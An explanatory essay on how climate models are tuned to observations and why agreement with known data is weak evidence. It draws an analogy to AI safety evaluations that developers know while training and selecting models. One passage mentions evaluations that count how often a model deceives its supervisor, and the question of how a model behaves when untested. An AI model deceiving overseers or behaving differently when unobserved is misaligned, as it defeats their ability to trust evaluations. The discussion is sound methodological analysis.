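# Tuned Climate Models and Tuned Safety Evaluations: When Agreement with Known Data Is Evidence

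## Background: unresolved processes, hindcasts and safety evaluations

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, land surface and sea ice change over time. Scientists use these models to study how the climate works and to project how it will respond to greenhouse gases. Every model solves well-established equations of physics, but it also uses approximate formulas for processes too small to calculate directly, most importantly clouds. These formulas contain numbers that neither theory nor measurement determines precisely. Modellers adjust those numbers until the simulated climate resembles the observed one, a step they call tuning or calibration.

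Tuning makes a climate model's agreement with observations hard to interpret. The agreement may mean that the model's formulas capture how clouds behave, or only that tuning made the model fit the observations. AI companies may face a similar difficulty when they train a language model, check it against safety tests they already know, and report the scores as evidence of safe behaviour.

### What falls between the grid points

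A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, stacked in columns over the globe, and stores one value of temperature, humidity and wind for each box. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual horizontal spacing of global models as 25 to 300 km. The model computes the motion of the air down to that scale from the equations of fluid mechanics. A fair-weather cloud may be a kilometre wide, and the column of rising air inside a thunderstorm only a few kilometres. Hundreds of them fit inside one box, and their positions cannot be determined from the box's average humidity.

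A finer grid helps but requires much more computation. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of columns and usually halves the time step. Some models have a spacing of a few kilometres and simulate large storms explicitly, but they require too much computation for the many century-long runs that climate projection needs. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* that even at that spacing, the grid only partly resolves convection (the rising of warm, moist air) and still misses turbulence and the formation of droplets and ice crystals.

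Modellers therefore estimate the missing processes with parameterisations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a parameterisation in its glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), as a relationship between the larger-scale quantities that a model resolves and the averaged effect of the processes that it does not. In practice, a parameterisation is a function that takes box averages as input and returns an estimate of how the small-scale processes affect the box.

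Cloud fraction, the share of a box that cloud covers, makes a good example. ICON, a weather and climate model developed in Germany, uses a formula that the meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist and co-workers published in 1989. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*. Its main input is relative humidity H, the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most the air can hold at that temperature. Below a critical humidity H₀ there is no cloud. Between H₀ and a saturation value Hₛ, the cloud fraction C is

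C = 1 − √[(Hₛ − H) / (Hₛ − H₀)]

If Hₛ is 100% and the critical humidity H₀ is 80%, a box at 90% humidity has a cloud fraction of 29%. Warming the box without adding vapour lowers its relative humidity H, which shrinks the cloud. Lowering H₀ to 70% raises the cloud fraction of the same box at 90% humidity to 42%. ICON uses the cloud fraction to calculate radiation and the formation of rain and ice, so changing H₀ alters how much sunlight the simulated planet reflects.

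The critical humidity varies with height, and the Sundqvist scheme has four adjustable numbers in all. The scheme's structure is its formula, and a setting is one choice of the four numbers. Tuning ordinarily changes the setting but not the structure. The rival Xu-Randall scheme has a different structure, which also uses the amounts of cloud water and ice in the box and has only two adjustable numbers. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) reports that even a simple linear formula using relative humidity and temperature outperforms Sundqvist's. No setting of Sundqvist's four numbers can add a separate dependence on temperature, because the formula has no temperature term.

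### Energy in, energy out

Averaged over the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth sends energy back to space as reflected sunlight and infrared radiation. The global temperature holds steady when the outflow equals the inflow. If the outflow is smaller, the planet warms until the hotter surface and atmosphere radiate enough to restore the balance.

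A radiative forcing is a change in this balance due to an outside cause, such as added carbon dioxide or a volcanic eruption. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the relevant chapter of the IPCC's latest full assessment, put the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47. A feedback is a change that the warming causes and that in turn adds to the warming or reduces it. Melting ice, for instance, exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. To a first approximation,

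N = F + λΔT

where N is the energy imbalance, F the forcing, ΔT the warming so far, and λ the feedback parameter, which sums up how strongly the planet's radiation responds to each degree. In a stable climate λ is negative. The equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming at which N returns to zero after carbon dioxide has doubled, or −F/λ. From the physics of the individual feedbacks, the chapter estimates λ at −1.16 watts per square metre per degree, which gives about 3.4°C. Its best estimate from all the evidence together, including past climates and the recorded warming, is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

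Clouds affect this sum in two ways. They cool today's climate by about 20 watts per square metre, according to Hourdin and colleagues, though that figure is uncertain by several watts. An error of one fifth in the simulated cooling is as large as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Clouds also change as the planet warms, and the chapter identifies this cloud feedback as the largest contribution to the overall uncertainty in feedbacks. It estimates the feedback at +0.42 watts per square metre per degree, with a range from −0.10 to +0.94. If every other feedback stays at its central value, moving the cloud feedback from the bottom of that range to the top raises the sensitivity from roughly 2.3°C to 6.1°C. Other evidence narrows this spread, but a model's sensitivity still depends in large part on its cloud schemes.

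In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) find that Earth's energy imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995, and that human activity had warmed the surface by 1.37°C by 2025, relative to 1850–1900.

### Simulating a past that everyone knows

Modellers cannot yet check a projection for 2100, so they check hindcasts, which are simulations of a past period whose outcome is already known. A hindcast can cover anything from ten days of weather to the whole industrial era. The model does not take the known outcome as an input, but the people who build and adjust the model have seen that outcome.

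The record they compare with is often a reanalysis. To make one, a forecasting centre feeds decades of measurements from weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites through a single fixed version of a weather model, which fills the gaps in a physically consistent way. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is among the most widely used. A reanalysis is close to observation, but the weather model supplies much of the content where measurements are thin, and the coverage and errors of the instruments change over the decades. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, mention known errors in the intensity of ERA5's tropical cyclones, which matter for the AI models that learn from it. Similarly, the scientists who prepare one standard satellite dataset on the energy balance adjust the measured fluxes so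 that the global balance comes out at a plausible value.

An AMIP simulation, named after the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, is a hindcast in which the modeller runs the atmosphere without a simulated ocean and prescribes the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The set-up takes little computation and separates errors in the atmosphere from errors in the ocean. But the sea surface cannot drift from the record, and the prescribed temperatures already contain much of the warming of recent decades. A model that reproduces this warming in an AMIP run therefore relies more on observations than one that also computes the ocean. AIMIP, a recent comparison of AI climate models, uses the same design.

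### Learned components

For most of the history of climate modelling, people wrote parameterisations by hand, from physical reasoning and field data. A newer approach keeps the same kinds of inputs (box averages) and outputs (estimates), but uses machine learning to determine the function between them. *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019) describes the usual procedure. Researchers build a training dataset from a detailed reference simulation, fit a learning algorithm to it and check its predictions against data set aside for testing. Then they put the result into the climate model in place of the old scheme.

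Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, followed this route for cloud microphysics, the growth, freezing and fall of droplets and ice particles. They ran ICON on a 5 km grid, kept twelve simulated days, and averaged the output to boxes of 80 km. Their neural network takes in eight quantities for each box: pressure, temperature, and the amounts of vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail). It returns the rates at which temperature and the six forms of water change. The reference data came from a simulation that used a hand-written microphysics scheme. From these data, the network could learn the effect of storms that the 5 km grid resolves and the 80 km grid does not. A perfect score against them would show that the network agrees with the fine-grid model, and that it agrees with nature only as far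 as that model is right.

An offline test compares the component's output with reference data, one input at a time. In an online test, the component runs inside the full model, where its output changes the atmosphere and therefore its own next input. Results from the two tests can differ greatly. In an early comparison, Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, trained a neural network and a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on the same 3 km simulation. Offline, the network explained more of the variation at every level of the atmosphere. Online, in a model with a 200 km grid, the run with the network crashed after about seven days, while the run with the random forest completed the ten-day simulation. They suggest that the coupled model soon produces states unlike any in the training data. A random forest can return only averages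 of outputs in its training data, so its predictions stay within their range, whereas a network can extrapolate far beyond it. Small errors can also spread from one variable to the next and grow, which *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) calls an error cascade.

Sarauer and colleagues measured the gap in more detail. They trained one network design on growing amounts of data, scored each version offline on three held-out days of the twelve, and recorded how long the full model ran before it became numerically unstable. The offline score is R², the share of the variation in the reference data that the scheme reproduces.

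| Training samples | Offline R² | Stable online run |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 0.74 | at least 10 years |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so the offline score is informative. But nobody could have predicted the difference between five days and ten years from a change of 0.67 to 0.74. A much smaller network, trained on 20 million samples, scored 0.68 and lasted two months. The long runs also depended on constraints the team imposed by hand. Without a rule against negative amounts of water, the simulations crashed within days.

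Crashes are becoming less of an obstacle. Lin and colleagues trained 90 networks, using designs inspired by the winners of a public competition with about 700 teams, and ran them all online. They found that several quite different designs could run stably, though a stable run may still have the wrong climate. Offline and online tests still agree only some of the time. Extra inputs, including latitude and the recent history of convection, improved every design offline, but online the same kind of change could reduce the drift of one design and make another unstable.

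### Language models and their safety evaluations

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The trained model can continue almost any document, including harmful ones. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same numbers further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely. The ratings may come from people, other models or automatic checks. Developers usually produce many candidate versions and choose among them partly by their test scores. Some of these tests are safety evaluations, which are sets of prompts or scenarios with a scoring rule, meant to measure behaviour that is harmful or misaligned (at odds with what the developer intended).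 One evaluation may count how often the model helps with a request for a weapon. Another may give it a simulated office job and count how often it deceives its supervisor. The score directly measures how often the model misbehaves on prompts of that kind, called the evaluation distribution, but its behaviour elsewhere has to be inferred.

### The question

Suppose someone puts a new thermometer in melting ice and slides the scale until the mercury lines up with 0°C. The correct reading in ice doesn't test the thermometer, because the same adjustment would make any tube read 0°C there, even one so uneven that it reads 60°C in water at 50°C. Putting the thermometer in boiling water would test it, because the scale is fixed by then and the reading could be wrong.

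A climate model has many adjustable parameters and is compared with many observations. Tuning it to match one observation also changes how well it matches others that nobody was targeting, so it is often unclear which agreements come from the tuning and which from the model's structure. The same doubt arises about a language model's evaluation results when its developer knew the evaluation while training the model and choosing the version to release. Independent tests are also hard to get in both fields, because climate scientists most need to predict a warmer climate that no instrument has recorded, and safety evaluators most need to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

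## How cloud and convection parameters are tuned

Tuning starts once modellers have settled a model's structure and grid. Hourdin and colleagues report that some modellers avoid calling this step "calibration" because it also compensates for faults in the model's formulas, including undiscovered ones.

### From one scheme to the whole climate

Tuning ideally begins with a single scheme. A team runs one column of the model's atmosphere with the model's own cloud and convection schemes, prescribing the winds and other outside influences. The team compares the result with a large-eddy simulation, which covers a small area on a grid of tens of metres and computes the main motions inside clouds directly. Both simulations start from the same state and have the same outside influences, so differences between them probably come from the schemes. Column runs also take very little computing time. But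 atmospheric processes interact so strongly that tuning one scheme alone is often difficult.

Next, modellers tune whole components by running the atmosphere over observed sea surface temperatures, as in an AMIP simulation, or the ocean under prescribed winds, rainfall and radiation. Finally, they couple the components and adjust their parameters again, because errors that the prescribed conditions limited can now grow.

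*Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning* (Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes the tuning of IPSL-CM6A-LR, a French climate model, which took more than two years and went through 15 versions. For each version, the team ran the atmospheric model for a couple of simulated years at a time, changing between three and ten parameters one by one. They then proposed a new setting, tested it, and repeated the process up to five times. Changing one parameter at a time near the previous setting hides how parameters compensate for each other, so the team also kept running single-column tests to check that a better global result had not come from worse clouds.

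### The usual parameters

Most of the parameters that modellers adjust describe clouds, because these are poorly known and important for radiation. *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model* (Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 tuning parameters for clouds, convection and turbulence in ICON's atmosphere. The table gives four of them, with their allowed ranges.

| Parameter | Effect of raising it | Allowed range |
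|---|---|---|
| Entrainment rate in deep convection | Rising plumes mix in more of the drier air around them and weaken | 30-fold |
| Conversion of cloud water to rain | Convective clouds rain out sooner and hold less water | 23-fold |
| Fall speed of cloud ice | Ice leaves high clouds sooner | 20-fold |
| Critical relative humidity, upper troposphere | Cloud forms only in moister boxes | 50% to 90% |

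The ranges are wide partly because some of these quantities have no exact counterpart in nature. Many schemes represent all the rising plumes in a grid box as one average plume, and no instrument can measure how fast that average plume mixes with its surroundings. Modellers take a starting value from theory, a rough estimate, a detailed simulation or a related observation, then tune it.

Changing one such number, the fall speed of ice crystals, alters the energy budget of the whole planet. Crystals that fall faster leave the cloud sooner, so less ice cloud remains aloft. Ice clouds reflect sunlight, so the planet absorbs more when there are fewer of them. Ice clouds also absorb infrared radiation from the warmer surface and air below, and emit less to space because their tops are cold, so more infrared escapes when there are fewer of them. Hourdin and colleagues show both effects in four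 model versions that use the same formula for the fall speed, multiplied by an adjustable factor. Modellers can adjust that factor until absorbed sunlight and outgoing infrared are both close to the observed 240 watts per square metre, give or take 4.

The changes in absorbed sunlight and outgoing infrared partly cancel in the energy balance. If a faster fall speed adds 3 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight and 4 of outgoing infrared, the balance changes by only 1. A modeller who wants to change the sunlight alone needs a different parameter, such as one that controls rain from low clouds. The tops of low clouds are nearly as warm as the surface, so removing some of them hardly alters the infrared. The fall speed also changes radiation more at some latitudes than at others, so adjusting it to correct the global average can disturb the contrast between the tropics and higher latitudes,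 which drives the winds.

A learned scheme can remove some of these tuning options. The microphysics network of Sarauer and colleagues has no adjustable fall speed, so they had to tune ICON through its other schemes.

### Why the energy balance comes first

The planet absorbs almost exactly as much energy as it emits. Hourdin and colleagues put the difference at about 0.5 watts per square metre, far less than the uncertainty in either flux. Most of this excess energy warms the ocean. A model with a larger imbalance in its simulated pre-industrial climate will drift until it settles at the wrong temperature.

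The feedback equation, N = F + λΔT, gives the size of the error. An unwanted 1 watt per square metre acts like a forcing F and changes the temperature by −1/λ before balance returns. In climate models, λ lies between about −0.6 and −1.8, so the shift is 0.6 to 1.7°C. This agrees well with the 0.5 to 1.5°C that Hourdin and colleagues report from coupled simulations. At the upper end, the error is as large as all human-caused warming so far. Yet 1 watt per square metre is well within the uncertainty about how much clouds cool the planet.

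The energy balance has to be right to a few tenths of a watt per square metre, and modellers can't reach this precision by getting every part of the model right. To save computing time, many models do not recalculate radiation at every time step, and this shortcut alone can cause errors of several watts per square metre. Hourdin and colleagues conclude that some cancelling of errors is probably unavoidable, and even desirable, in current models. They ask only that the final settings still give acceptable results when modellers test individual processes.

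### What the modelling centres do

In August and September 2014, Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 centres that develop coupled models of the atmosphere and ocean. Each centre gave one answer, usually after several people discussed it. Twenty-two said they adjusted parameters to obtain desired properties such as the energy balance.

All three levels of tuning were in use: 83% of centres tuned with prescribed or otherwise simplified sea surface temperatures, 74% with a coupled model in its pre-industrial state, and 44% with single-column models. The poll listed 26 possible tuning targets. Seventy per cent of centres gave the net energy flux at the top of the atmosphere the highest rating, "decisive". Global surface temperature came next, with 26%. Centres most often reported frequent adjustments to cloud microphysics (65%), convection (52%) and cloud fraction (52%). Many also changed the reflectivity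 of snow and sea ice, but less often.

Nearly all the centres (91%) thought tuning the global temperature or the energy balance was justified, but they were divided on whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. Hourdin and colleagues point out that these groups were attending a workshop on tuning, so they may have been more comfortable with the practice than modellers elsewhere.

No later poll of that breadth seems to have appeared. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers*, found the same common core but important differences. Some centres aim for today's slight energy imbalance and others for the balance that presumably held before industrialisation. They also differ in whether they use short weather forecasts to find errors. Two models can therefore match the same observation when only one was tuned to match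 it.

### Minimising a cost function

The French procedure relied on experts deciding what to try next. A formal alternative is to write down a single number for how badly a setting fits, and let an algorithm make that number as small as possible. A typical cost function is

J(θ) = Σₖ wₖ [(fₖ(θ) − rₖ) / σₖ]²

Here θ is a parameter setting, fₖ(θ) is the model's result for target k, and rₖ is the observed value. The error scale σₖ makes errors in watts and percentages comparable, and the weight wₖ reflects how important the modeller considers that target.

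The weights can determine which setting scores best. Suppose setting A misses the energy target by 1 error unit and the cloud-cover target by 3, while setting B misses them by 2.5 and 1. If the score is the weighted sum of squared errors, B is better with equal weights, at 7.25 against 10. With four times the weight on energy, A is better, at 13 against 26. The algorithm still depends on the modeller's judgement, but the modeller must state that judgement in numbers, so others can repeat the tuning.

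*Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) adjusts 24 parameters in the ICON climate model with the Nelder-Mead algorithm, which keeps a small group of trial settings and repeatedly replaces the worst with a new one, usually on the far side of the others. Each trial needs a climate simulation, so computing time soon limits the search. Many teams therefore fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the climate model, to a modest number of simulations and use it to search for better settings.

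A model can match its tuning targets more closely without being better overall. *Improving the quasi-biennial oscillation via a surrogate-accelerated multi-objective optimization* (2025) applies an emulator to E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, to improve its simulation of a slow, regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. Many models simulate this reversal poorly, but according to the paper, tuning a model to improve such variations can make its average climate less accurate. Multi-objective methods address this by measuring the error on each target separately instead of adding the errors up, so the modeller can see how much improving one target worsens another.

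Even an excellent fit may not lead to the right parameter values. Paul and Proistosescu (2026) tested this in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*. Nobody can check it with real observations, because nobody knows the right values. So they ran a single-column version of the US model CAM6 at its default setting, for a site on the Great Plains, and treated the output as observations. They then ran the same model with 500 other settings of 31 parameters and picked the best match.

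The best match reproduced the profile of cloud fraction to within about 0.01, but only two or three parameters came out near their true values, and these differed between experiments. When Paul and Proistosescu used an emulator to match radiation instead, the misfit fell almost to zero, but the typical parameter error was about 0.4. The error scale appears to run from 0 to 1 across each parameter's allowed range, in which case two values drawn at random from the range would differ by about as much. Modellers call it equifinality when many different settings produce nearly the same output.

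Paul and Proistosescu did better with a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to every setting instead of choosing one. For the nine most influential parameters, the error fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since the errors for the best matches appear to average over all 31 parameters, including many that hardly affect the output and that no method could recover. The method also gave high probability to at least one wrong answer. Radiation again constrained the parameters only weakly, and vertical cloud profiles constrained them better. The experiment covers one site and one season, but it suggests that radiation, the target most centres call decisive, is a poor guide to whether individual cloud parameters are right.

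### Ruling settings out

History matching starts from the idea that there may be no single best setting worth finding. Modellers instead discard the settings that are clearly unacceptable and keep all the rest. Couvreux, Hourdin and colleagues (2020), in *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning*, the first of two papers under that title, set out the method for single-column models. They run the model at about ten settings per parameter, spread evenly over the allowed ranges, and fit an emulator to the results. For any other setting θ, the emulator gives an expected result E[f(θ)] and a variance Var[f(θ)], which expresses how uncertain that prediction is. They then calculate the implausibility

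I(θ) = |r − E[f(θ)]| / √(σᵣ² + σ_d² + Var[f(θ)])

The numerator is the distance between the reference value r and the prediction. The denominator combines three sources of error:

- σᵣ² is the variance of the error in the reference itself. Couvreux and colleagues estimate it by repeating their large-eddy simulation with different grids, areas and options.
- σ_d² allows for structural error, the mismatch that remains because the scheme's formulas are imperfect.
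- Var[f(θ)] is the emulator's own uncertainty, which shrinks as modellers add runs.

The usual cutoff is three standard deviations. For any distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within that distance of the mean, so this cutoff seldom discards a good setting by chance.

In an invented example, the target is outgoing infrared, with a reference value of 240 watts per square metre. The standard deviations are 2 for the reference, 2 for structural error and 1 for the emulator, so the denominator is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. A setting with a predicted 246 has an implausibility of 2, and the modeller keeps it. One with a predicted 252 has an implausibility of 4, and the modeller discards it. If the emulator's standard deviation had been 4, the denominator would have been 4.9 and the modeller would have kept the second setting, with an implausibility of 2.4, because the emulator's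 prediction would have been too uncertain to rule it out. The modeller would then run the real model at more of the remaining settings, refit the emulator and test again, repeating this until few further settings are ruled out. With several targets, a setting normally has to pass all of them, though modellers may allow one or two misses when the list is long.

Sometimes no setting of a scheme's parameters reproduces the reference within the stated tolerance, and the modellers must either accept a larger error or change the formulas. Minimising a cost function never rules out every setting, because even a poor scheme has a best one. Couvreux and colleagues therefore recommend against such optimisation when developing schemes.

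Couvreux and colleagues' judgement of a scheme still depends on σ_d, which they treat as the error the modeller is prepared to tolerate. In the example, raising σ_d from 2 to 4 lowers the implausibility of the discarded setting to 2.6, so the setting is kept. They admit that the tolerance is hard to choose in advance and suggest trying several values. If no settings are kept even under a generous tolerance, that is strong evidence against the scheme. Any settings that are kept are weaker evidence in its favour, since they may have been kept only because of the tolerance chosen.

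The companion paper gives some reason to trust the procedure. For three parameters that the French team routinely tuned by hand, history matching on a few single-column cases gave values very close to those from the long manual effort. According to the same paper, in a fair comparison between an old and a new scheme, at least one setting of the new scheme should beat every setting of the old one, which hand tuning can't show because it explores too few settings.

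Bonnet and colleagues applied a variant to the full ICON atmosphere on an 80 km grid. They ran the model with 30 settings of six parameters, each for one simulated year after a year of spin-up, and fitted emulators that captured about 80% of the variation in the results. They then chose 29 of 300,000 emulated settings for a second round of ICON runs. One of these runs met the targets for both sunlight and infrared, but its global cloud cover was still about 1 percentage point below one satellite record and 3 below another. The records differ by more than 2 points, so the shortfall may be small, but if it is real, something else in the model must be reflecting too much sunlight. A different set of seven parameters could reach the observed cloud cover, but the results of those runs varied more than twice as much. Because more rounds would have taken a lot of computing time, the team continued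 from the best run of the second round.

Bonnet and colleagues use a variant of history matching that is a weaker test, because its selection step can never reject every parameter setting. They keep only the emulator's variance in the denominator and consider observational uncertainty later, when they evaluate the finished runs. They also adjust the cutoff automatically so that the number of settings that pass always matches the number they want to run next. This makes the search efficient, but only the later comparison with observations can show that a set of parameters is not good enough.

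Their results also suggest that a tuned value is specific to a particular model and grid, unlike a true physical constant, which would not need adjusting when the grid changed. Developers had earlier tuned the same six parameters by hand in an older version of ICON with a 160 km grid and obtained more cloud. On the finer grid, none of the settings the team tried for these parameters did as well.

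### Structural error

The tolerance σ_d stands for the hardest part of the problem. The standard treatment goes back to 2001, when Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, allowed for a mismatch that remains even at the best-fitting setting. In the notation of O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, an observation z made under conditions x is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

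where η is the model's output, ε is the measurement error and δ is the discrepancy, an unknown function for everything the model's structure gets wrong. Ordinary tuning leaves out δ and so treats the model as perfect apart from its parameter values.

O'Hagan illustrates the consequences with a simple machine, which Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan had studied in detail in 2014. The machine turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the efficiency, and the true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan fitted this model to noisy observations with x between 0.1 and 4. Eleven observations gave an efficiency of 0.562 with a standard error of 0.029, and ninety-one gave 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012. The extra data left the estimate about as wrong as before but made it look much more certain, with the true value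 more than six standard errors away.

The wrong value also gives better predictions than the true one. At x = 6, outside the range of the data, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. The line fitted to unlimited data, with a slope of 0.565, predicts 3.4, while the model with the true efficiency of 0.65 predicts 3.9. The fitted value partly compensates for the friction the model omits, much as a tuned ice fall speed can compensate for an error in some other cloud process. Better predictions therefore do not prove that a parameter has its correct physical value.

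Adding δ to the equation makes the uncertainty estimate more realistic but does not remove the uncertainty. For any efficiency β, the model fits perfectly if δ is the difference between the real output and βx. Even unlimited data would determine only the sum of βx and δ, not how much each contributes. When O'Hagan let δ be any smooth function that averages zero, the range of likely efficiencies became much wider but still did not include 0.65. More observations improved predictions within the range of the data but not at x = 6, because observations below x = 4 provide no information about friction above it.

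Information from outside the data can help separate the terms. Someone who knows about friction can say beforehand that the loss is zero when the machine is idle and grows with effort, which rules out many false combinations. In climate modelling, large-eddy simulations and measurements of individual clouds can provide such information because they constrain a scheme without using the global totals that modellers tune. But they mostly describe clouds in today's climate. To project a warmer climate, modellers also need to know how the discrepancy changes outside the observed range, a requirement that O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

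## Matching past warming through errors that cancel

O'Hagan's fitted efficiency predicted well because it made up for friction that the model left out. A climate model can match past warming in a similar way. If it responds too strongly to greenhouse gases but overestimates the cooling from air pollution, it may still reproduce the observed rise in temperature. Errors that cancel in the quantity a modeller checks are called compensating errors, and they may not cancel in the quantity the modeller wants to predict.

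### How much a model warms

While the planet is warming, most of the energy imbalance N goes into the ocean. The ocean takes up heat faster the more the surface has warmed, so N is roughly κΔT, where κ is the ocean heat uptake efficiency. Putting this into the feedback equation, N = F + λΔT, gives κΔT = F + λΔT, and therefore

ΔT = F / (κ − λ)

Because λ is negative, κ − λ is the sum of two positive amounts. For each degree of warming, these are the heat that enters the ocean and the extra energy that escapes to space. Hourdin and colleagues report that κ lies between about 0.5 and 1.2 watts per square metre per degree in climate models, and that κ − λ averages about 2. They put the forcing in 2003 at around 1.7 watts per square metre, which gives 0.85°C of warming.

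Other combinations of forcing and feedback give the same answer. The two models in this table are invented, and their numbers are only illustrative.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past forcing F (W/m²) | 1.7 | 1.105 |
| Ocean heat uptake efficiency κ (W/m² per °C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Feedback parameter λ (W/m² per °C) | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Past warming | 0.85°C | 0.85°C |
| Warming under a future forcing of 4.5 W/m² | 2.25°C | 3.46°C |

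These models have indistinguishable past warming, but model B projects over 50% more warming than model A under the same future forcing. With the IPCC's forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, equilibrium sensitivity is 3.0°C in model A and about 6.6°C in model B. If the real climate resembles model A, model B's forcing is too weak and its sensitivity is too high, and these errors cancel in its past warming.

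Two models can disagree about past forcing mainly because of aerosols, the fine particles that come from burning fuel, among other sources. Aerosols reflect sunlight and alter clouds, which offsets part of the greenhouse forcing. The size of this offset is uncertain, although the greenhouse forcing itself is fairly well known. *The Impact of Process-Based Warm Rain Constraints on the Aerosol Indirect Effect* (Jing and Suzuki, 2018) cites the IPCC's 2013 estimate of −0.45 watts per square metre, with a range from 0 to −1.2, for the effect through clouds alone. The forcings of models A and B differ by only 0.6, so the two models could differ by that much in their cloud effects and both stay within that range.

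Aerosol cooling can't hide a high sensitivity indefinitely. It has changed little since the 1970s, and it is unlikely to grow because governments are cutting pollution for health reasons. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, therefore call a reasonable match with past warming a "necessary, but insufficient test" for projections. Even if model B kept its extra 0.6 watts per square metre of cooling, it would warm by 3.0°C, still much more than model A.

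Natural variability also limits how precisely past warming can test a model. Hourdin and colleagues estimate that this variability alone shifts a century's warming by about 0.1°C either way. We can't average it out because we have observed only one twentieth century, so once a model is within 0.1°C of the record, a closer match isn't further evidence for the model.

### Forcing and sensitivity across models

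The climate modeller Jeffrey Kiehl looked for this kind of compensation among real models in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007). According to extracts in *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on the sceptical blog Climate Audit, he examined nine coupled models and two simpler energy balance models. All reproduced the twentieth century's warming to within 25%, although the sensitivities of climate models in general use differed by at least a factor of two.

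Kiehl found that the total human-caused forcing also differed by a factor of two, and that the more sensitive models had weaker forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. Modelling groups had no standard aerosol dataset at the time, so they could easily end up with different values.

Selection could produce an inverse correlation among eleven models even if nobody adjusted the forcing to fit. If many groups chose forcing and sensitivity independently but published only the models that warm by about the right amount, the published models would satisfy F ≈ ΔT(κ − λ) with nearly the same ΔT, so the more sensitive ones would have weaker forcing. Mauritsen and co-workers wrote in a 2012 paper, quoted at second hand in Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part five* (2017), that a model unable to reproduce the century's warming "would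 probably not see publication".

Mauritsen and Roeckner add some indirect evidence of selection. If development decisions vary a model's feedbacks more or less at random, a few models should be extremely sensitive, because sensitivity is −F/λ and rises steeply as λ approaches zero. No such models appeared in two successive rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments. Centres may have discarded them, but Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to include any.

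The correlation was less clear in the next generation of models, from CMIP's fifth round. Hourdin and colleagues still think Kiehl's result could mean that some groups had tuned to past warming, perhaps inadvertently. Mauritsen and Roeckner conclude that groups in general probably had not tuned to it explicitly.

A related pattern appeared in the sixth round, whose models had much higher sensitivities on average because of stronger cloud feedback. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021) reports that models with a more positive cloud feedback also had stronger cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds, and that the two offset each other over the historical period. Shared physics could explain part of this. The rate at which cloud water turns into rain influences how clouds respond to both aerosols and warming, so changing it may alter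 both effects, even if nobody has looked at the temperature record.

### Three versions of one model

Comparisons across models leave the cause uncertain because the models differ in many ways. *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model* (Golaz, Horowitz and Levy, 2013) instead compares three versions of a single model, CM3, from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). CM3 was the laboratory's first coupled model in which aerosols change clouds. Cloud droplets form on aerosol particles, so clouds in polluted air have more and smaller droplets, which makes them reflect more sunlight. These clouds may also last longer, because small droplets are slow to merge into raindrops.

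The three versions differ mainly in a threshold radius, the average droplet radius above which cloud water in CM3 begins to turn into rain. A higher threshold delays rain, leaves more cloud, and makes clouds more sensitive to pollution. If pollution shrinks the average droplet radius from 12 to 9 micrometres, for instance, a cloud stops raining with a threshold of 10.6 but keeps raining with a threshold of 6.0.

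CM3's standard threshold was 8.2 micrometres. Golaz and colleagues took the two alternatives, 6.0 and 10.6, from other GFDL models, so neither was outlandish. Changing the threshold upset the energy balance, and they restored it by adjusting two other poorly known parameters. One controls how fast mixing with the surrounding air erodes a cloud, and the other affects how readily vapour condenses on aerosols. They then ran each version five times from 1860 to 2005.

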